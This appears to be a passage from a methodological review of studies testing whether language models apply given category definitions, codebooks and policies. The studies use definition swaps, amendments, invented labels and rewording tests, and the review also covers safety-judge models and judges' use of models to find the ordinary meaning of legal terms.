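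The swap test needs reference labels only to measure accuracy. A researcher without reference labels could compare the model's labels before and after the swap and count how often they changed along with the definitions.

### The November 2026 audit

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran the swap on a larger scale. They used three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared: news stories about U.S. protests from the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), with 8 categories; the BFRS reports, with 12; and sentences from party manifestos, with 49. For each dataset, they rearranged the category names ten times so that every definition had a new name, and had Mistral-7B label the same 1,000 texts under each arrangement. An entry's clarifications and examples, if it had any, moved with its definition.

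| Dataset | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Gave some other label | Gave no valid label | Expected adherence from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCC | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| BFRS | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Manifesto | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The last column is one divided by the number of categories, the rate expected from picking labels at random. Mistral-7B followed the moved definitions at about that rate, and slightly less often on CCC.

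A perfect score was not possible, because a model can follow a definition only as well as it can recognise what the definition describes. With the codebook intact, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size) was 0.64 on CCC, 0.55 on BFRS and 0.42 on Manifesto. A model of the same ability that always relied on the definitions it was given might therefore have followed the moved definitions in roughly 40% to 65% of cases, far above the actual results.

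Mistral-7B did not ignore the definitions altogether, since moving them clearly affected its labels on BFRS. Agreement with the original labels there was only 20.9%, although the model's F1 had been 0.44 with category names and no definitions. However, the moved definitions mostly pushed its labels towards a category that neither the name nor the definition supported. On CCC, where names such as "rally" and "march" make the category fairly clear, moving the definitions left its labels nearly unchanged.

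Mishra and colleagues also gave 200 texts from each dataset to a model about ten times larger, Llama-3.3-70B, under one rearrangement. It followed the moved definition in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, and in none on Manifesto. It kept the original label in 57% of cases on CCC, 45% on BFRS and 49.5% on Manifesto. Size may have helped on BFRS, where Mistral-7B followed the moved definition in only 6% of cases on the same texts. But a single rearrangement is weak evidence, since Mistral-7B's adherence on BFRS varied considerably across the ten rearrangements in the main audit.

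### What fine-tuning and retrieved examples add

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on labelled examples, can raise scores substantially. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. To test whether such gains come from better use of the definitions, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset and repeated the audit with the same texts and rearrangements.

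Agreement with the original labels rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points, and in all 60 comparisons for individual rearrangements. Definition adherence fell for both models on CCC, by 3.9 and 3.0 points, and showed no reliable change in three other combinations. It improved only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2.0 points, while agreement with the original labels rose there by 4.6 points.

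This is probably because the original name was always the right answer in the training data, so the models could learn which texts go with which names without using the definitions. The result is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model on old labels and later amends the rule. Different training data might prevent it. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026), models trained on shuffled pairs of names and definitions did no worse when the definitions were moved to other names.

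Another common way to raise accuracy is to retrieve the labelled examples most similar to the new text and put them in the prompt. With 8 to 20 examples, Mistral-7B's development F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.58 on Manifesto and from 0.55 to 0.79 on BFRS. The gains on CCC were smaller, and Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse there with examples than with the codebook alone. Retrieving two examples for every category generally worked less well than retrieving the closest ones overall, even though it put 98 examples in the Manifesto prompt instead of eight.

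Most of the gain from adding retrieved examples on Manifesto and BFRS did not require a language model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the most common label among the retrieved examples and uses no definition, reached an F1 of 0.765 on BFRS. That is 88% of the way from Mistral-7B's score without examples to its score with them. On Manifesto, the classifier covered 74% of that distance. The language models were most useful when the retrieved examples had conflicting labels. When all the examples had the same label, copying it was at least as accurate as using a language model.

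To test how examples interact with definitions, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories in each dataset, such as protest and rally in CCC. They kept the retrieved example texts fixed and varied their labels. The table gives F1 on the test texts, scored against the swapped definitions.

| Dataset and model | Moved definitions, no examples | Moved definitions, examples with old labels | Moved definitions, examples relabelled to match |
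| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCC, Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| CCC, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| BFRS, Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Manifesto, Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Manifesto, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The Manifesto results are the least informative, because only about 18% of the texts belonged to the exchanged categories. On CCC and BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B followed the moved definitions fairly well without examples, but much less well when the prompt included examples with the old labels. A platform that amends its policy but leaves old examples in the prompt could have the same problem.

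Relabelling the examples brought the scores close to normal, but the models may have copied the new labels from the examples rather than begun to use the definitions. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels on the BFRS examples and supplied no codebook, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the other label on 89% of the test texts it had previously placed in one of the two categories. Adding the original codebook reduced this only to 79%.

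### When do definitions change the label?

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, June 2026) reports similar tests on political event coding, which records what one actor did to another. The categories depend on details that a keyword search would miss. For example, an activist's hunger strike counts as a threat when he announces it, a protest when he carries it out, and yielding when he ends it after negotiations.

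Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores) of 0.46 when given only the category names, and 0.63 when given a codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the codebook changed 21% of the labels on a subset of 312 texts. Overall accuracy only went from 0.62 to 0.63, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the instability.

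With the detailed codebook, the models had a weighted F1 of 0.52 when neutral names replaced the familiar ones, but only 0.08 when each definition was paired with a different familiar name. A prompt that gave labelled examples but no full definitions reached only 0.15 with neutral names. The models could therefore make considerable use of definitions when the names gave no hint of the meaning, but they rarely followed a definition that conflicted with a familiar name.

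However, the swapped prompts had a flaw, which He and colleagues acknowledge. They renamed the codebook entries but left the original names in the instructions and in parts of some definitions. A prompt might rename the protest category MOBILIZE but still include an instruction to code certain events as PROTEST. The score of 0.08 may therefore reflect contradictory instructions as well as reliance on familiar names.

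Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found that models both follow the definitions they are given and rely on prior knowledge. They tested every way of matching the definitions to the labels in several tasks. In one, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, it sorts mental-health posts by the aspect of well-being they concern, and in a third, it separates hate speech from offensive and normal posts. The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each cell gives the score with correctly placed definitions, then the average score with misplaced ones.

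| Model | Sentence inference | Mental health | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.35, 0.17 | 0.42, 0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.32, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.10, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues describe an answer that follows a misplaced definition as a misclassification, so these scores appear to treat the original label as correct. If so, a large fall in the score suggests that the definitions had an effect, and a small one suggests that the model kept to the usual meaning. If GPT-4 had followed all six arrangements of the inference definitions equally well, its six scores would have averaged zero, and the five for misplaced arrangements about −0.17. Those five actually averaged 0.74.

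Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from the table that models generally give priority to the explicit definitions, but the inference results suggest the opposite. Definitions mattered more for mental health and hate speech, where GPT-4 and Phi-3 lost much of their score. Mistral-7B's hate speech score barely changed with misplaced definitions, but it was so close to chance that little can be concluded from it. These scores do not distinguish following the definitions from other changes, so a drop could also mean that the definitions confused a model, as in the BFRS audit.

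The results also depended on how wrong the definition was. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the models contradictory inference definitions, GPT-4 declined to answer and Llama 3's score fell to 0.08, from 0.36 with correct definitions. They also tried a subtler change, saying that one sentence follows from another if it is possibly true, instead of necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the altered and the correct definitions. Applying the looser definition should have moved many sentence pairs into the "follows" category and lowered the score against the original labels, so GPT-4 seems to have kept the boundary it had already learned.

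### Models' prior concepts

A model's existing idea of a category can also help or hinder it when the definition has the right name. Researchers at Caltech studied this with nine models and several datasets of toxic or hateful posts, where each dataset had its own definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), an article about the work, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might be toxic under the rules of an online game but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group.

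Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the answer resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. After the team removed average differences between datasets, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs. Similarity is therefore useful for choosing between models, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy.

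Casanova and colleagues also looked at texts that a model had labelled wrongly when given only the category's name. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected 34.8% of these errors, but only 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. The team calls this "decision stickiness".

When a model still makes an error after being given a definition, the cause may be something other than its prior beliefs. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes mistakes in applying a definition from mistakes caused by an incomplete one, which even a perfect coder would make. The original human labels can also depart from the written definition. In the Caltech tests, one hate-speech definition borrowed from another dataset gave slightly higher average accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, 82.6% against 82.0%. The 34.8% therefore measures how often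 a better prompt makes a model agree with past labels, which is not quite the same as how often the model follows the definition.

The experiment with borrowed definitions gives stronger evidence that models use the definition they are given. The models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts with narrow definitions that required an attack on a protected group, and 9 to 13 points too many with the broadest definitions. Their average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong for the task.

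Taken with the swap tests, this suggests that models widen or narrow a familiar category more readily than they rename it. But a change in the total number of flags doesn't show that the model changed its decisions on the right texts. A model given a narrow definition could flag fewer posts overall without checking whether each one attacks a protected group.

### Would a sensible coder follow a swapped definition?

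A person who found "march" defined in a codebook as a gathering that stays in one place would probably suspect a mistake, and might reasonably correct it if nobody was available to ask. A model that keeps the original label may be doing what the researcher would normally want, and GPT-4's refusal to use contradictory definitions looks more sensible than following them.

This objection explains the CCC results better than the other results. A coder who spotted the mistake and corrected it would return the original label, as Mistral-7B did for 56% of the CCC texts. On BFRS and Manifesto, most of the model's answers matched neither the original label nor the moved definition, so correcting the mistake cannot be the main explanation there. The objection doesn't apply to the elephant test either, because a strange exclusion that the codebook marks as important is hard to mistake for a typing error.

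Silent correction is also risky when an unusual definition is intentional. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) discusses a distribution contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. A model that restored the usual meaning would wrongly tell the distributor to report misuse of names not in the exhibit. Testers could make the swap fairer by stating that the new meanings are deliberate and letting the model report that a codebook looks inconsistent.

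The other weakness of the swap is that it leaves every category's boundary unchanged. Mishra and colleagues say that their audit tests whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary. A model could pass by matching each definition's general subject to the text and copying the attached name, while overlooking every exception. Another could fail the swap and still handle an ordinary amendment correctly. Most changes to a policy or statute are amendments, so the swap is a poor guide to how a model will handle them.

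### Neutral and invented names

Replacing the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1 gives a model no reason to treat an unexpected definition as a typing error, because the new names have no usual meaning. It can also show why a model doesn't follow the definitions it is given. When Mishra and colleagues used neutral names in the test with moved definitions and old examples, Mistral-7B's F1 on CCC rose from 0.22 to 0.48, which suggests that the familiar names had been a major obstacle. On BFRS it rose only from 0.37 to 0.40, so the old examples were probably the bigger obstacle there.

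A neutral name works only if nothing else in the prompt reveals the category. A definition that begins "a protest is..." still contains the original name, as did some definitions in the study by He and colleagues. Testers should search the whole prompt for the original names. They should also run the test without definitions, in which case a model should score no better than chance.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested models with and without definitions of invented category names. Models sorted 48 workplace messages into four categories, called tomil, varek, selmo and drava, based on how each message arranged a conclusion and its reason. Without definitions, most models scored near the 25% expected by chance. With definitions in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every message correctly in all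 five runs with reasoning turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 52.5%.

These results show that strong models can apply a definition when nothing else in the request conflicts with it. Lin tested conflicting definitions by leaving the correct ones in the system prompt and putting mismatched ones in the schema, the part of the request that specifies the format of the answer. GPT-5.5's score fell from 100% to 73%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 100% to 93%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's to 7%. Even a strong model may therefore apply an outdated copy of a rule left elsewhere in the request.

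### Frontier models and explicit redefinitions

Most of the models in the swap tests are small or several generations old, and larger models have responded better since at least 2023. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023) gave models correct and deliberately false guidelines. Two small Llama 2 models performed about the same with either version, while GPT-3.5 reacted more to the change.

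Larger models did not always do better, though. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) includes a task that explicitly gives a word or symbol a new meaning. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that keeps the usual meaning answers 3. All the model families did better than chance at their smallest size, but more than half were at or below chance at their largest.

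Frontier models have largely overcome this problem. In 2026, Wu and Xiao gave 1,244 of these items to newer models. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both GPT models returned to the usual meaning on about 98% of items, so the redefinitions had changed their answers.

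The items are much easier than a codebook because each one explicitly gives a single new meaning, with a simple question about it. They show that Mistral-7B's failures do not carry over to frontier models in general, but not how GPT-6 Astra would handle 49 rearranged definitions, some with exceptions, alongside old examples.

Real contracts are harder. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions whose answers depended on how a commercial contract defined a term. Without the definition, it got 320 wrong. Adding the definition corrected 163 of these errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 79% to 84%.

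Some of the remaining errors may come from the test rather than from GPT-5.6 Terra. Another model wrote the questions and answers, and when two models checked a sample of 20 from the contracts, both agreed with the official answer on only 13. Some definitions also refer to other parts of the contract that GPT-5.6 Terra was not given. Wu and Xiao could not determine how much each problem contributed, so we don't know how many of the 157 errors were failures to apply a definition the model had been given.

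When the definition is missing from the prompt, even the best models often use the word's usual meaning. On questions about invented businesses that used common words in special senses, GPT-6 Astra was wrong 36.5% of the time without the definitions, compared with 4.2% for words that kept their usual sense. Systems that show a model only the passages that seem relevant can leave out the definition. In Wu and Xiao's tests of such retrieval on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

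### Testing a realistic amendment

The best test for a policy or statute is usually an amendment that its drafters could plausibly make. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium and CAMEO disagree about whether supportive rallies count as protests. A researcher could write two versions of one codebook, one that counts these rallies and one that excludes them, and run both on the same news stories. The model should change its labels for stories about supportive rallies but not for stories about demonstrations against a government. Both versions use the term "protest", and neither looks like a typing error.

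The toy threat rule allows a similar test. Suppose an amendment extends it to cover deliberate damage to a person's property as well as physical injury. The post "Priya, I'm coming round tonight to smash your windscreen" becomes a threat, while the back-door post remains one and the exam post still is not. If a model flags the windscreen post under both versions, it was probably reacting to the menacing tone rather than applying the original definition. If it flags the post only after the amendment but also starts flagging the exam post, the new wording may just have made the model stricter overall.

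## Does the verdict change only when the rule's meaning changes?

A model may change its verdict just because the rule is worded differently, so an amendment test needs a control version of the rule that is reworded but keeps the same meaning. If the model is applying the rule, its verdicts should stay the same when only the wording changes and move in the right direction when the rule becomes stricter or looser.

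The toy threat rule covers posts that say the writer will "physically injure" an identifiable person. Changing this to "cause bodily injury to" should have no effect on any verdict. A strict version of the rule might cover any unwanted physical contact, and a lenient one only serious injury. The post "Omar, I'm going to slap you when I see you" is then a threat only under the strict version, while the back-door post is a threat under both.

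| Model | Rule reworded | Strict rule replaced by lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the rule | Same verdicts | Stops flagging the slap post, still flags the back-door post |
| Ignores the rule | Same verdicts | Same verdicts |
| Reacts to any new wording | Some verdicts change | Some verdicts change, in either direction |
| Reacts only to a lenient tone | Same verdicts | May stop flagging both posts |

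Many tests check only whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), for example, measures whether models' verdicts survive a rewording of the prompt. A keyword filter that doesn't use the rule at all would get a perfect score on a test like that. Changing the rule's meaning would expose the filter, but on its own that test can't show whether a model responded to the new meaning or just to the new words.

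*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ran both halves of the test on models that check the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code. The model reads a policy and a record of what an agent did, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". The main policy had six clauses, on matters such as illegal activity, fraud and sharing user data without authorisation.

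### Certifying that two wordings mean the same

Weng and colleagues used three kinds of rewrite meant to preserve the policy's meaning. One changed the grammar, for instance from active to passive. Another substituted synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions from the middle of a clause to the front.

A language model wrote these versions, and three people compared each with the original on six dimensions:

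- the force of the rule (must, should or may)
- the conduct it covers
- its exceptions
- who has to justify the conduct
- the default verdict when the facts are uncertain
- how serious the conduct has to be

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six unchanged. Of the rewrites, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the team had the rest rewritten until they passed.

This is a demanding standard, but a lawyer might still reject some of the results. One example in the paper starts with the rule "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The synonym version forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". But a home address can be private without being confidential, and a manager can authorise a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. The version that puts the exception first says that sharing is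 "acceptable" once someone has verified authorisation, while the original only forbids sharing without it. These differences in meaning will rarely matter, but they may explain a few of the changed verdicts.

### Excess flips

Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, even at the setting that minimises randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and calculated how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this rerun noise from the flips that followed a rewrite:

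excess flip rate = flips after rewriting − flips between identical reruns

If 12% of verdicts change after a rewrite and 3% change when nothing has changed, the excess flip rate is 9%.

| Model | Flips between identical reruns | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
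| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Subtracting the baseline rate, at which verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, matters most for GPT-5.4-mini. Its verdicts changed after roughly 7% to 9% of rewrites, but its baseline rate was almost as high, so little of that change seems due to wording. For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, the overall excess over the baseline was small but statistically significant.

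Weng and colleagues' headline result is that equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond rerun noise. That figure is for DeepSeek when exceptions were moved, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 15%. Gemini had a higher figure, 10.4%, when only the grammar changed, but its results are less certain because it often returned malformed answers. Counting each malformed answer as a flip would raise Gemini's overall excess over rerun noise from 7.6% to 26.6%.

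In one case, an agent had republished material from a public-health website, which human annotators labelled safe. DeepSeek also classified this as safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again when the policy's grammar was changed. It switched to "unsafe" when the policy used synonyms or put the exception first. In the version with the exception first, its explanation cited the ban on sharing private or confidential information, although the material was already public. Moving the exception may have led the model to treat authorisation as the main test, even for conduct that the clause did not cover.

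Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts also changed when the team added details to the policy that had no bearing on the rule, such as a version number and a review date. These figures include rerun noise, but noise should push verdicts both ways about equally, and 35 of the 43 flips went from safe to unsafe. The official-looking details seem to have made the four smaller models slightly stricter.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, had no excess flips under any of the three equivalent rewrites. This is good evidence that a stronger model can largely overcome the problem, although it comes from one model and 200 records. Sol still gave different verdicts in 6.3% of pairs of identical runs, so a user who runs it once will sometimes get a verdict that a second run would reverse.

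The subtraction may also hide a small effect. The paper appears to compare the verdict after a rewrite with the majority verdict from three reruns, but it measures noise by comparing single runs with each other, and those disagree more often. If a model gives the less common verdict on a case 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run differs from the three-run majority only about 12% of the time. Subtracting 18% would then be too much, so Sol's true excess could be slightly above zero.

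### Strict and lenient policies

For the second half, Weng and colleagues wrote two policies with the same six categories. The strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and made "unsafe" the default when in doubt. It treated sharing any user data as unsafe unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. The lenient policy used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and favoured "safe" in borderline cases. It treated sharing as unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or significant harm.

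Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Across the five models, 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, so the models were plainly responding to the policy.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, switching between policies changed more than four times as many verdicts as equivalent rewrites did for Gemini, and about 20 times as many for DeepSeek. For these switches, the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. The conclusion fits smaller changes of meaning better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced fewer excess flips in DeepSeek and Claude Haiku than moving the exceptions did. Even this comparison is loose, because people who checked the rewrites meant to alter the meaning slightly found no change in 30% of them.

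A shift in the right direction is also easy to achieve. The lenient policy included an instruction to lean towards "safe", so a model could pass by following that instruction alone and overlooking the new threshold in each clause. A better test would check whether the right verdicts changed.

The data allow a rough version of that check. Many of the records came from ASSEBench, where people labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ. A model's verdict on a clear case should stay the same when the standard is relaxed, but the four smaller models changed 30% to 68% of these verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini changed 59% of its verdicts on clear cases and 70% on ambiguous ones. ASSEBench's two standards are not identical to the two policies, so not all of these changes are errors. But the models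 seem to have become more lenient on clear and ambiguous cases alike, like the model in the last row of the toy table.

### Flips on clear cases

A verdict that changes with the wording is easier to excuse when people also find the case difficult. Weng and colleagues therefore counted "unreasonable" flips, where the verdict on a clear case changed even though the rewrite kept the rule's meaning. These made up 18% to 43% of all flips in the rewriting experiment, or 15% to 34% when rewrites that moved exceptions were excluded.

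These percentages are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts, and they include noise from reruns. They also depend on the mix of cases. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were meant to preserve the rule's meaning, and two-thirds of the ASSEBench cases given to DeepSeek were clear. If its flips had fallen at random, about 40% would have counted as unreasonable, close to the 43% observed. GPT-5.4-mini saw equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, so random flips would have given 30%, compared with the 18% observed. Of the two models, only GPT-5.4-mini had clearly fewer unreasonable flips than chance would produce.

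For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 31%. Rewriting caused no more flips than rerunning did, so most of Sol's "unreasonable" flips were probably noise.

The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. The first three models had similar rates on ambiguous cases, between 3.3% and 4.0%. So disagreement among people about hard cases can't explain why rewording changed these models' verdicts.

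### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their three measures into one score, where 1 is best and negative results count as 0:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips that are unreasonable)

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how its malformed answers are counted.

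Sol scores below GPT-5.4-mini even though Sol had no excess flips and all its strict-to-lenient flips went in the right direction. Sol lost points only for its share of unreasonable flips, the measure most affected by noise and the mix of cases. DeepSeek lost about 0.65 points for unreasonable flips and only 0.07 for excess flips.

Penalizing unreasonable flips as a share of all flips also produces odd rankings. Suppose one model flips on 10 cases, five of them unreasonably, and another flips on 100, 20 of them unreasonably. The second model has four times as many unreasonable flips but loses 0.30 points for them, while the first loses 0.75.

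The weights reflect the team's own view of how costly each failure is. The team drew 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four smaller models in nearly all of them. The winner therefore hardly depends on the weights, though every draw used the same three measures. The team also chose the multiplier of 5, so that the worst result would land near zero. Weng and colleagues say that the models differ by more than a factor of 20, from 0.70 to 0.03, but without the multiplier the same two results would be 0.94 and 0.81.

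The score doesn't reliably detect a model that ignores the rule, either. It depends on the direction of the flips between the strict and lenient policies but not their number, so a single flip in the right direction is enough for full marks. Weng and colleagues recommend publishing the separate measures, including the number of strict-to-lenient flips, alongside the score. These measures are more useful than the score itself.

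A model's results under one policy cannot be assumed to hold under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller models under the first policy but the highest (6.1%) under the second, where Claude Haiku had the lowest (0.5%). Results can also change over time. When the team repeated the original test, DeepSeek's share of unreasonable flips fell from 43% to 29%, and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. The company may have updated the model between the two tests.

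### Judge Newsom's questions

American judges often give a term its ordinary meaning, the one ordinary speakers of English would understand, and some have begun to ask language models what that meaning is. The words of the statute or contract are fixed, but whoever consults a model can phrase the question in many ways.

The best-known example is the trampoline dispute, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), which the Eleventh Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court, decided in the insurer's favour. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he had looked up "landscaping" in several dictionaries but found no one test that covered every case. Requiring natural materials would exclude garden paths, and requiring an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but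 he could not explain why.

A clerk then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer covered changes to land for aesthetic or practical purposes, including paths and fences. Newsom then asked about the trampoline itself, though he later thought that asking this might have been a mistake. The court instead decided the case on Snell's insurance application, which was part of the policy under Alabama law and stated that he did not install recreational equipment.

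Newsom returned to the subject later that year in *United States v. Deleon* (11th Cir. 2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether this "physically restrained" the cashier, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. Dictionaries define each word but not the phrase. ChatGPT and Claude both described restraint by physical force or a device. When Newsom asked Claude the same question again, it gave a slightly different answer, which worried him.

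He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each. According to the American Enterprise Institute, he found that the answers had a common core. He argued that the small variations resemble those a survey of ordinary Americans would produce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) notes that he still wants judges to use dictionaries and other traditional tools.

This experiment measured only the variation between answers to identical prompts, which Weng and colleagues subtract. It could not show whether a different wording would have changed the answer. Newsom also asked for a definition, and models can agree on a definition but disagree on how it applies. Most people would accept that handcuffs physically restrain someone, but the dispute was about whether pointing a gun at someone does, and the federal appeals courts disagree on that question.

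### Nine ways to ask about insurance

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts, wording each dispute in nine ways. Each dispute describes a type of cover and a loss, and asks whether the policyholder is covered, considering how ordinary speakers would understand a particular term. Two wordings asked whether the policyholder was covered, one offering "yes or no" and the other "no or yes". A third asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. The last two offered the verdicts as options A and B, in either order.

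A model that understood the dispute and the question would reach the same verdict every time, even though it would sometimes have to answer "yes" and sometimes "no". Models did this in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" shifted one 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

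Much of this inconsistency has little to do with the meaning of insurance terms. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A gives five "covered" verdicts and four "not covered" ones on every dispute, whatever the facts. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes and answered "covered" to all 138 when asked the plain question, so it was probably repeating a default answer.

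GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same verdict for all nine wordings on only five disputes, but for at least seven of the nine on 125. Full agreement is a strict standard, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which Purushothama and colleagues admit is hard for people too. Even so, leaving out the four wordings that most often produced an outlying verdict raised full agreement to only 33% across the models.

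Jonathan Choi ran an earlier experiment with far more wordings and far fewer disputes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took five contract scenarios from *Generative Interpretation* (2023), in which Arbel and Hoffman proposed asking models what contracts mean and tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases for each scenario and measured how the probabilities of the two possible answers varied. He found that the models' judgments were "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model".

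The two designs have different weaknesses. Choi's 10,000 prompts examine five disputes in detail, but those disputes may not be typical. The paraphrases also changed the wording of the scenario itself, sometimes substantially, without the kind of human certification that Weng and colleagues used, so some of the changed answers may have been correct. Purushothama and colleagues kept the facts fixed and covered many more disputes, but they mostly tested small or older models, and their wordings include confusing negatives that a judge would be unlikely to use.

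Both experiments show that someone who wants a particular answer can often get it by trying different prompts. A lawyer could submit only the favourable result, and the court would have no way of knowing how many other prompts the lawyer had tried.

### What defenders reply

*State of What Art?*, a 2024 paper on testing language models, recommends using many wordings of a prompt instead of one and combining the results in a way that suits the purpose. This works well when the model is usually right and its errors differ from one wording to the next. If a model is right under 70% of wordings and its errors are independent, the majority verdict over nine wordings is right about 90% of the time. But if it is right under only 40%, the majority verdict is right about 27% of the time, so combining the results makes the model more consistently wrong. The parties can also argue about which wordings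 to include.

Reports should give the combined verdict along with the number of wordings that produced each answer. "Covered" is the majority verdict whether nine of nine wordings produce it or five of nine do, but only a unanimous result suggests that the wording does not matter.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that critics overstate the problem. They found that part of the sensitivity reported for language models comes from how researchers score the answers. This criticism applies less to tests that record a plain "yes" or "no", though Gemini's malformed answers show that the scoring method can still change a result considerably.

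Defenders also point out that human judgments vary. Framing affects people too, and a judge who relies on intuition may overestimate how many others share it. *Generative Interpretation* cites research on this "false consensus bias," in which both laypeople and judges answered questions about contracts. The experiment on insurance disputes can't show whether people or models are more sensitive to wording, because its human participants saw only one version of each question.

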